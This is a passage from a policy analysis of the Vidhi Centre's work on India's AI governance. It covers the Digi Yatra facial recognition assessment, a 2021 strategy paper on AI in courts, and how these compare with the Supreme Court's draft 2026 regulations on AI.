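NITI Aayog had helped create the project that it paid Vidhi to assess. In 2021 the foundation asked NITI Aayog to find a start-up to develop the central system. NITI Aayog appointed an expert committee and ran a competition with the foundation and Amazon Web Services, among others. Outlook Business' *Digi Yatra App Has Always Been Under Our Full Control* reports that, according to the foundation, Digi Yatra started on NITI Aayog's own computing infrastructure.

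Vidhi compared Digi Yatra's written policy with NITI Aayog's seven principles. It did not measure how often the cameras failed or for whom. The table lists the main safeguards Vidhi found and the main changes it recommended.

| Principle | Existing safeguard | Vidhi's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | An international standard for face images | An agency to publish standards on errors, bias and explanations; continuous passenger feedback |
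| Equality | Special handling for older and disabled passengers | Separate consent from every adult, instead of from the "head of the family" |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | A manual alternative; a competition that used 11,157 images of 1,000 people, some in disguise | A permanent manual alternative; representative training data; notices in English and a local language |
| Privacy and security | Credentials on the passenger's own phone; deletion of travel data 24 hours after departure | Time limits for every type of data; clear limits on security exceptions; opt-in consent for commercial services |
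| Transparency | Audits by "independent teams" and government agencies | A clear definition of those teams, with room for non-government auditors; a procedure for errors |
| Accountability | A channel for complaints about airlines and travel agents | A full complaints process with appeals; monitoring of performance; binding terms for suppliers |
| Positive human values | None listed | A right to withdraw consent or delete data if new uses emerge; legal limits on sharing with government agencies |

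The most valuable findings concern exceptions in the policy. Officials promised to delete facial data after 24 hours, but the policy lets the system's operators "change the data purge settings based on security requirements". It also lets them share passenger data with any security or government agency under whatever protocols exist at the time.

Vidhi wanted such sharing to meet the test from *Puttaswamy*, the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling. The state would need a valid law and a legitimate aim, and the intrusion would have to be proportionate. Vidhi thought the same test would apply to all of Digi Yatra if it became compulsory.

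The report also made recommendations for other public and private uses of facial recognition. An organisation deploying a system should appoint an expert committee to set acceptable error rates, oversee the system's use and report every year. Developers should accept outside audits, let a human take over doubtful cases, and build software that gives no answer when its confidence is too low. Public buyers should assess the risks before inviting bids, and should publish error rates for different groups. People harmed by a system should be able to go to an ombudsman and get compensation if they have lost money. Vidhi also asked for rules on liability, bias and transparency, which it said could take the form of statutes, codes of practice or self-regulation.

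### From NITI Aayog's draft to Vidhi's paper

NITI Aayog first released the report in November 2022 as a discussion paper in its own series, open for public comment. In the acknowledgements of *Responsible AI for All* (2022), NITI Aayog calls Vidhi its "Knowledge Partner" and thanks Jauhar, Vipra and two colleagues. It also credits two of its own staff with contributions to the writing and mentions input from several ministries. The acknowledgements do not mention any payment to Vidhi.

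The April 2024 version is labelled a research paper. Its title page says that Vidhi conducted the study with financial support from NITI Aayog. In a disclaimer, NITI Aayog declines to confirm the data or the method and says that responsibility for the findings rests "completely" with Vidhi. A version uploaded in June 2024 has the same disclaimer but is labelled a white paper. It is still described in the text as the third paper in NITI Aayog's series.

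Disclosing who had paid was an improvement. The disclaimer is harder to accept, because NITI Aayog's staff had helped write the draft. It also made the recommendations easier for the government to ignore by attributing them only to Vidhi.

In the later text, Vidhi was more cautious about the benefits of Digi Yatra, adding that nobody had yet done an in-depth assessment of whether it improved service. But it also softened some demands, for example by changing "must" to "may" in the statement that an agency must take responsibility for publishing standards. It also removed the draft's observation that cameras can capture faces covertly.

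The biggest change concerned data protection. The draft had urged the government to introduce a codified data protection regime as soon as possible, with rigorous standards for biometric data (Zee Business, *Government needs to bring codified data protection regime at earliest*). It had also opposed exemptions for state agencies, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation. The 2024 recommendations replace this with one sentence about MeitY's involvement in establishing the framework. Parliament had passed the DPDP Act eight months earlier, with broad exemptions for the state, and the report should have assessed what the Act meant for Digi Yatra. Elsewhere, the report still refers to a "prospective" data protection law.

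It was also out of date in saying that Digi Yatra operated at only three airports. The system had reached Kolkata, Pune and Vijayawada in April 2023, according to ICAO's *DigiYatra Overview*.

### What the critics wanted

The Internet Freedom Foundation responded to the 2022 draft with help from Anupam Guha of IIT Bombay. Jain summarises its objections in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*. The foundation's main objection was that the draft had not properly addressed police use of facial recognition, which it considered the most harmful use. It counted at least 29 projects run by state and city police. It asked for a ban on police use and on software said to read emotions from faces.

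The 2024 text did not satisfy this objection. It explains why police use is more dangerous than a check at an airport, and cites Vipra's Delhi study. But it recommends neither a ban nor the pause Vipra had proposed, and it allows some secrecy for urgent surveillance. The two projects differ even though Jauhar and Vipra worked on both. The difference could reflect NITI Aayog's funding or just the choice of Digi Yatra as the subject, though the recommendations were meant to cover other uses.

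Jain also criticised the draft's reliance on explanations. Vidhi wanted software to show which parts of a face had contributed to a match, but Jain replied that this makes no difference to a police officer who arrests the wrong person. Vidhi kept the recommendation. Jain's criticism is fair as far as the arrest goes, but such an explanation could still help a defence lawyer challenge the match in court.

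Jain also argued that errors at airports would be common. Bengaluru's airport handled 94,330 travellers on one day in October 2022, so an error rate of 2% would mean almost 1,900 failed checks. This assumes that every traveller uses Digi Yatra, which is voluntary. Jain's more damaging complaint was that Vidhi had assessed version 7.5 of the policy, but the group could find only version 5.2 through official sources. The 2024 report nevertheless praises the policy as a model of public disclosure.

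A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) went further, asking for a moratorium on all uses of facial recognition until Parliament passed a statute authorising them (Singh, Kansra and colleagues, 2022, *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*). The group wanted the moratorium on police use to continue until the technology was 100% accurate. If Jain is right that machine learning will always make some errors, police use would be banned permanently.

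Vidhi and the JNU group disagree mainly about consent. Vidhi treated Digi Yatra as a voluntary agreement that could operate under existing data rules. The group argued that consent should not be enough, because people cannot foresee what might happen to their facial data. It wanted data collectors to have a duty to ensure that no harm results. Vidhi's position is reasonable for an airport with a good manual alternative, if passengers know they have a choice. It is much weaker for a welfare office, where people who refuse could lose their benefits.

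Singh and colleagues also complained that the draft offered no remedies and that its audits had no clear purpose, standard or source of funding. The 2024 text provides for an ombudsman and compensation. It also calls for accredited auditors and defined criteria, but doesn't specify who would pay the auditors. It does not adopt the moratorium or the demand for a statute before any use.

### What Digi Yatra adopted

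The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Digi Yatra Biometric Boarding Policy* (2025), a reply to Parliament, confirmed that passengers can still use the manual process without giving facial data. This matches Vidhi's recommendation, but the programme was already voluntary before Vidhi assessed it. Lokmat Times (2023) reported that in August 2023 a parliamentary committee recommended "mandatory adoption" at all airports. This could have meant adoption by airports rather than by every passenger.

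It is more doubtful whether airports always get consent in practice. In January 2024 the aviation minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, wrote that airport kiosks had to get passengers' consent before capturing their faces. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Know Your Rights DigiYatra Edition* says that airports sometimes enrol people without consent. It advises passengers to look at the screen beside the security officer and select "No" if it offers a face scan.

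The ministry told Parliament in March 2025 that Digi Yatra had undergone a comprehensive CERT-In audit (CERT-In is the government's cybersecurity agency) and had been found compliant with industry best practice. But Parliament's transport committee found that no comprehensive independent audit had taken place, according to The Mainstream's *DigiYatra faces scrutiny over biometric data security and lack of independent audit*, an undated trade report. The committee wanted a neutral, specialised agency to examine consent, storage, retention and the risk of misuse. Vidhi had recommended similar checks, so the committee's request suggests that the foundation had not yet met that recommendation.

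The committee also found it unclear how the system collected, stored and shared data, and questioned whether it had made boarding faster. Passengers had used it more than 86 million times by then. *What India's DigiYatra Reveals About the Architecture of Frictionless Travel*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, points out that outsiders have few ways to check because the foundation is not subject to the Right to Information Act.

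Rediff Money's *Digi Yatra Policy* (2024) carried a news agency story about Vidhi's recommendation on deletion, which called for clear rules on all passenger data. The committee's concerns about retention, published later, do not indicate that the foundation had produced such rules.

After reports that a former supplier, Dataevolve Solutions, was under investigation, the Digi Yatra Foundation told Outlook Business that it no longer worked with the company, had always controlled the app and had not had a data breach. Vidhi had recommended binding data-security terms for suppliers, but the foundation's denial does not show what terms its contract with Dataevolve contained.

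The DPDP Act will give passengers more protection than the older data rules that Vidhi examined. The Digi Yatra Foundation is a data fiduciary under the Act, so from May 2027 it will have enforceable duties on consent and security. The Act does not set accuracy standards for facial recognition.

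## AI in the courts: the 2021 strategy paper and later court rules

In the same year as its facial recognition papers, Vidhi published a plan for AI in India's courts, written with a new legal institute at TCG CREST, a research organisation in Kolkata. S.A. Bobde, then Chief Justice of India, launched it online on 15 April 2021. TCG CREST's *Launch of strategy paper on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists Jauhar, Sengupta and Vaidehi Misra from Vidhi as authors, along with three academics from scientific institutes. Srikrishna spoke at the launch, as did L.N. Rao, the judge who then chaired the Supreme Court's AI committee. The plan therefore reached the judges best placed to act on it, although Bobde retired eight days later.

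The Supreme Court had already introduced SUVAS, an AI translation tool, in November 2019, and was piloting SUPACE, which uses AI to retrieve facts and precedents from case records.

### Court administration and judges' decisions

Vidhi's *Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System* describes two kinds of use for AI. Software could help administer the courts by scheduling hearings, drawing up daily case lists, checking electronic filings and sorting documentary evidence. It could also support judges' decisions by doing legal research and speeding up routine matters such as traffic fines and motor accident claims.

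The boundary between administrative and judicial decisions is not firm. DAKSH, an Indian organisation that studies the courts, pointed out in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Judiciary* (2022) that administrative decisions affect judicial ones. If software lists one prisoner's bail application for Monday and another's for three weeks later, the second prisoner stays in jail longer although no judge has ruled against him. Vidhi also counted the review of evidence as administration, but a program that overlooks a document can change who wins the case.

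The plan's survey of other countries made software that decides cases look more established than it was. It included the widely repeated story of a "robot judge" for small claims in Estonia, which the country's justice ministry later denied.

### The risks Vidhi identified

Vidhi described three immediate risks. The first was opacity, since a litigant can't challenge reasoning that nobody can explain to her. The second was bias, which can come from past cases in the training data or from the developers' own assumptions. The third was that judges would lose some of their autonomy. ThePrint's *Using AI tools in judicial process can improve justice delivery* quotes the plan's argument that people tend to use computers to save effort, so overworked judges might accept a program's answer without applying their own minds. Vidhi concluded that such tools might make adjudication worse.

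This last warning is the most useful, because it applies even to an accurate and unbiased tool. It also weakens the case for using AI to save time, since a judge who checks every output properly may save little.

Vidhi feared that the law would eventually stop evolving. A program trained on old judgments recommends what earlier judges would have done. If judges follow it, their rulings become the next training data and the old view becomes harder to change. For example, the Supreme Court had to overrule parts of two decisions, from 1954 and 1962, to reach its 2017 privacy ruling, *Puttaswamy*. A program trained on the earlier cases would probably have advised against doing so.

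Vidhi's other long-term concern was that AI could alter the judiciary's role as a check on government and Parliament. This could happen, for example, if courts depended for their software on the government, the country's biggest litigant.

### The roadmap, the charter and open data

The roadmap had three steps:

- Preparation: courts would adopt a charter, consult lawyers and others, promote research on governance and plan how to build up their own skills.
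- Support: the Supreme Court would expand its AI committee, publish open datasets and draw on private companies' innovations.
- Deployment in phases: the first generation of tools would handle administration, and its lessons would inform a second generation for judges' decisions. Courts would evaluate the effects along the way.

Starting with administration is sensible because mistakes there are usually easier to reverse. But even five years of excellent hearing lists from the first generation of tools would not show whether judges would defer to a program's assessment of a witness, and that kind of deference is the main danger in the second generation. Vidhi's summary of the roadmap doesn't include a test that the first tools must pass before the second generation begins.

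The draft charter was meant to protect due process and constitutional rights. Vidhi called it a "conversation starter" for a fuller legal framework, and wanted the charter's principles to improve the delivery of justice, secure individual rights, and leave room for the technology to develop.

Vidhi regarded open data as a precondition for all of this. It had already made the case in *Open Courts in the Digital Age* (Reddy, Jauhar and colleagues, 2020), whose team included fellows funded by Tata Trusts. According to Vidhi's summary of that report, India's courts had no open data policy and no system for collecting and publishing accurate statistics. Judgments had traditionally reached the public through printed law reports. The 2021 plan asked for machine-readable, non-sensitive data and for rules on sharing it.

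Open data would let outsiders test a court's software as well as build it. A researcher could check, for example, whether a compensation tool undervalued claims from one district. It is hard to decide which data is "non-sensitive", because court files often contain medical records, addresses and details of family disputes, and removing a person's name often doesn't hide their identity.

### A worked example: motor accident compensation

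Vidhi chose motor accident claims as a candidate for AI because, in its view, the tribunal's role is limited and rarely involves interpreting the law. Its proposed tool would catalogue the documents and extract what the judge needs to decide whether compensation is due, who must pay it and how much.

The amount can be calculated using the formula for fatal accidents that the Supreme Court laid down in *Sarla Verma* (2009) and *Pranay Sethi* (2017). Suppose a self-employed man of 35 who earned 20,000 rupees a month dies, leaving a wife and two children.

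1. His annual income was 240,000 rupees.
2. The tribunal adds 40% for the rise in earnings he could have expected, which makes 336,000.
3. It deducts a third for what he would have spent on himself, leaving 224,000.
4. It multiplies this by 16, the figure for his age group, to reach 3,584,000 rupees. Fixed sums for funeral costs and similar losses come on top.

Any spreadsheet could do this calculation, but deciding what to put into it is hard. If the family has no accounts and the judge accepts an income of only 12,000 rupees a month, the result falls to 2,150,400. If the judge finds that the man was a quarter to blame for the crash, the original figure falls to 2,688,000. These findings about evidence and credibility matter far more than the arithmetic. A program trained on past awards might also introduce bias here by copying a habit of undervaluing informal or domestic work.

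The commitment to due process and individual rights in Vidhi's charter would apply to this tool. That should at least let the widow and the insurer see which documents the program used and what income it assumed, and contest them before the judge rules. Given Vidhi's warning about saving effort, the judge should also reach a view on income and fault before seeing a suggested total.

Tribunals can also speed up these claims without AI. The Delhi High Court (2021) recorded that a procedure introduced in Delhi in April 2010 had led to awards within 90 to 120 days in 10,762 of about 21,820 cases filed by August 2012, a result that a compensation tool would need to improve on.

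### What the courts did next

In July 2025 the Kerala High Court issued a policy for its district courts, which DAKSH's *AI for Justice* describes as India's first to deal directly with AI in judicial processes. The policy bars judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments. The High Court then required district courts to use AI to record witness depositions from 1 November 2025, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025). They had to use Adalat AI, a start-up's speech-to-text tool, or an alternative that the High Court had vetted. Depositions are evidence, so a transcription error such as a missing "not" could decide a case, even though transcription looks like an administrative task.

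The Supreme Court's research centre published its *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025. The paper's principles include human oversight, verification, privacy, fairness, having specialists check translations, and limiting AI to administrative and routine functions. It also recommends ethics committees, disclosure, training and tools built in-house.

The white paper and Vidhi's plan describe SUVAS, the court's own translation tool, differently. Bhaskar and colleagues call it a prominent example of rule-based AI, which follows instructions that people have written. Vidhi called it a neural tool, meaning that it learns from examples. Mistranslations are easier to trace in a rule-based tool, where a person can look up the faulty rule, than in a neural network.

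In 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that the Supreme Court's registry had worked with IIT Madras on software that finds defects in filings and had given 200 advocates access to a prototype. Judges also have a research tool called LegRAA. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau described LegRAA and SUPACE as "early" steps. Vidhi had written about SUPACE's pilot nearly five years before.

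### The draft regulations of 2026

On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court published a draft of its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. The court's AI committee prepared the draft and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* reports that Justice P.S. Narasimha heads the committee. The regulations were still a draft on 6 August, when a law journal published the critique *Commitments without architecture* (2026). If the regulations are finalised, the Chief Justice of each High Court would choose when they take effect in that court and those below it, and could set different dates for different provisions.

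The draft is much more specific than Vidhi's plan, as the table shows.

| Subject | Vidhi's plan and charter, 2021 | Draft regulations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision-making | Preserve judges' judgment and autonomy; delay decision tools until the second phase | Judges alone decide; no risk scoring of people and no prediction of outcomes |
| Disclosure | Treats transparency and explanation as immediate challenges | Courts tell parties when AI materially assists; parties certify their own use |
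| Bias | Warns that data and design can perpetuate inequality | No system that introduces or amplifies bias; no demonstrably biased training data |
| Data | Open, machine-readable, non-sensitive datasets | Approval before training on personal data; anonymisation where feasible; no duty to publish open data |
| Audit | Feedback loops and evaluation of effects | Assessment before approval; an in-house audit at least once a year |
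| Liability | No rule in Vidhi's summary | Officers answer for their decisions; contracts divide liability between court and supplier |

The draft's strongest rule on human decision-making bans scoring people for flight risk, reoffending, bail or credibility, and no authority can waive it. Other safeguards are weaker because they allow exceptions. An officer must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but can skip the check by recording reasons in writing. If the court's AI secretariat has certified an administrative tool as reliable, its outputs don't have to be checked individually before use. The draft counts the listing of cases as administration, so an unchecked output could affect a prisoner waiting for a bail hearing.

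The draft's rules on opaque AI systems conflict. One provision subjects unexplainable systems to extra scrutiny and restricts them where liberty or legal rights are at stake, while another bans them wherever they may materially affect those rights. If judges read the ban literally, it could cover research tools built on large language models, because a model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Another part of the draft permits these tools.

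*Commitments without architecture* argues for a stricter standard in bail cases: a decision is not properly reasoned if any part of its basis is hidden in a private algorithm, even when the algorithm only makes a recommendation. This is the better rule. A judge could satisfy the draft's separate ban on decisions based "solely" on AI by signing a program's recommendation after a brief look.

The draft is also weak on audits. It says that "under no circumstances" may a court share source code or data with a third party for an audit outside its premises. This protects confidential files and might still allow outside experts to work on site, but it leaves courts largely checking tools they chose themselves. In its Digi Yatra report, Vidhi had asked developers to accept outside audits.

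In the widow's accident case, the draft would permit a program that lists and summarises documents, with approval and human supervision. A calculator that applies the Supreme Court's formula might need separate approval. A program that predicted her award from past cases would probably fall under the ban on predicting outcomes, and one that rated her honesty would certainly be unlawful. She should also be told if AI materially assisted the tribunal.

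Her remedies are weak, however. The draft's special complaint procedure covers only harm from prohibited uses. If an approved tool misread her husband's income, she would have to appeal or find a remedy in other law. The draft requires suppliers to indemnify the court against harm from defective software, but this protects the court more directly than it protects her. In *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R object to "misplaced accountability burdens" and to the risk of corporate capture. The first objection is strong where a judge is personally accountable for software that the judge did not choose and is not trained to inspect.

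### Is there evidence of Vidhi's influence?

The draft regulations do not name Vidhi, and the white paper's acknowledgements do not thank it. On its AI impact page, Vidhi claims credit for work on NITI Aayog's principles and facial recognition, but not for any court's AI rules. Vidhi's plan and the draft both include human oversight, fairness and transparency, but this is weak evidence that Vidhi influenced the draft, because these principles are also standard in the UNESCO and foreign court guidelines that Bhaskar and colleagues survey.

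One passage in the draft probably came from a different source, MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines. Its heading, "Innovation over Restraint", is the exact name of a sutra in the guidelines, and it states a similar preference. The draft also favours responsible adoption by default and requires courts to give written reasons for refusing a tool, whereas Vidhi wanted courts to hold off on decision tools until they had learned from administrative ones.

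In June 2020 the Supreme Court's e-Committee, which runs the courts' digitisation programme, appointed experts from Vidhi, DAKSH and Agami to a subcommittee to plan the programme's third phase (e-Committee of the Supreme Court of India, 2023). The court therefore sought Vidhi's advice on digitisation before the 2021 plan, but this doesn't show that the plan shaped the later AI rules. Vidhi may get another chance to contribute, because the draft would create a research centre whose experts include senior fellows from think tanks.

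### The plan after generative AI

Vidhi wrote its 2021 strategy paper for courts that would select a tool for a particular task, test it and introduce it in stages. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and gave judges, clerks and lawyers a general-purpose tool that no court had selected. A phased roadmap couldn't control it because people could use it on their own phones. *AI For Justice* (2026), which the UN Development Programme produced with DAKSH and the Digital Futures Lab, found that AI use in Indian courts was often experimental or "shadow" use, outside formal controls.

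The white paper cites a 2023 UNESCO survey of 563 judges, lawyers and other court professionals in 96 countries, in which 44% had used AI at work and 71% of those users relied on free versions. Several links in the white paper's own footnotes carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, but neither its acknowledgements nor its account of its methods mentions ChatGPT. The tags suggest only that someone used ChatGPT to find sources, which is harmless if that person then read them, but a disclosure rule would have to define this kind of use.

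The clearest gap in Vidhi's 2021 strategy paper is that its short-term risks did not include cases invented by AI. A trial court has since relied on AI-fabricated precedents in *Gummadi Usha Rani*, according to Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*. The Delhi High Court was more careful when a party offered it ChatGPT's output, holding that such output "cannot substitute" for human intelligence, as the Blavatnik School of Government (2026) reports. The 2026 draft makes anyone who files fabricated material fully responsible for it.

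Vidhi's warning about judges using AI to save effort has held up much better. With more than 50 million cases pending in March 2026, according to the Blavatnik School, it is obvious why judges would be tempted. Yet Chief Justice Surya Kant has said from the bench that AI is adding to court staff's work, DW reports.

The UNDP report also supplies some of the detail that Vidhi's roadmap lacked. It describes four assessments: whether a court is ready, how risky the proposed use is, whether the technology and its supplier are sound, and how the tool performs once in use. The supplier check addresses the risk that a court comes to depend on one company, a risk that Vidhi's call to harness private innovation could increase. DAKSH also found that projects rely on individual champions, and in a court these people may retire or be transferred.

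These assessments would improve the official tools, but they won't stop a clerk from pasting a confidential file into a free chatbot. The draft regulations forbid sending sensitive court data to an outside system without written authorisation, but courts would still have to discover any breach. Clerks will have less reason to break the rule if an approved tool works just as well.
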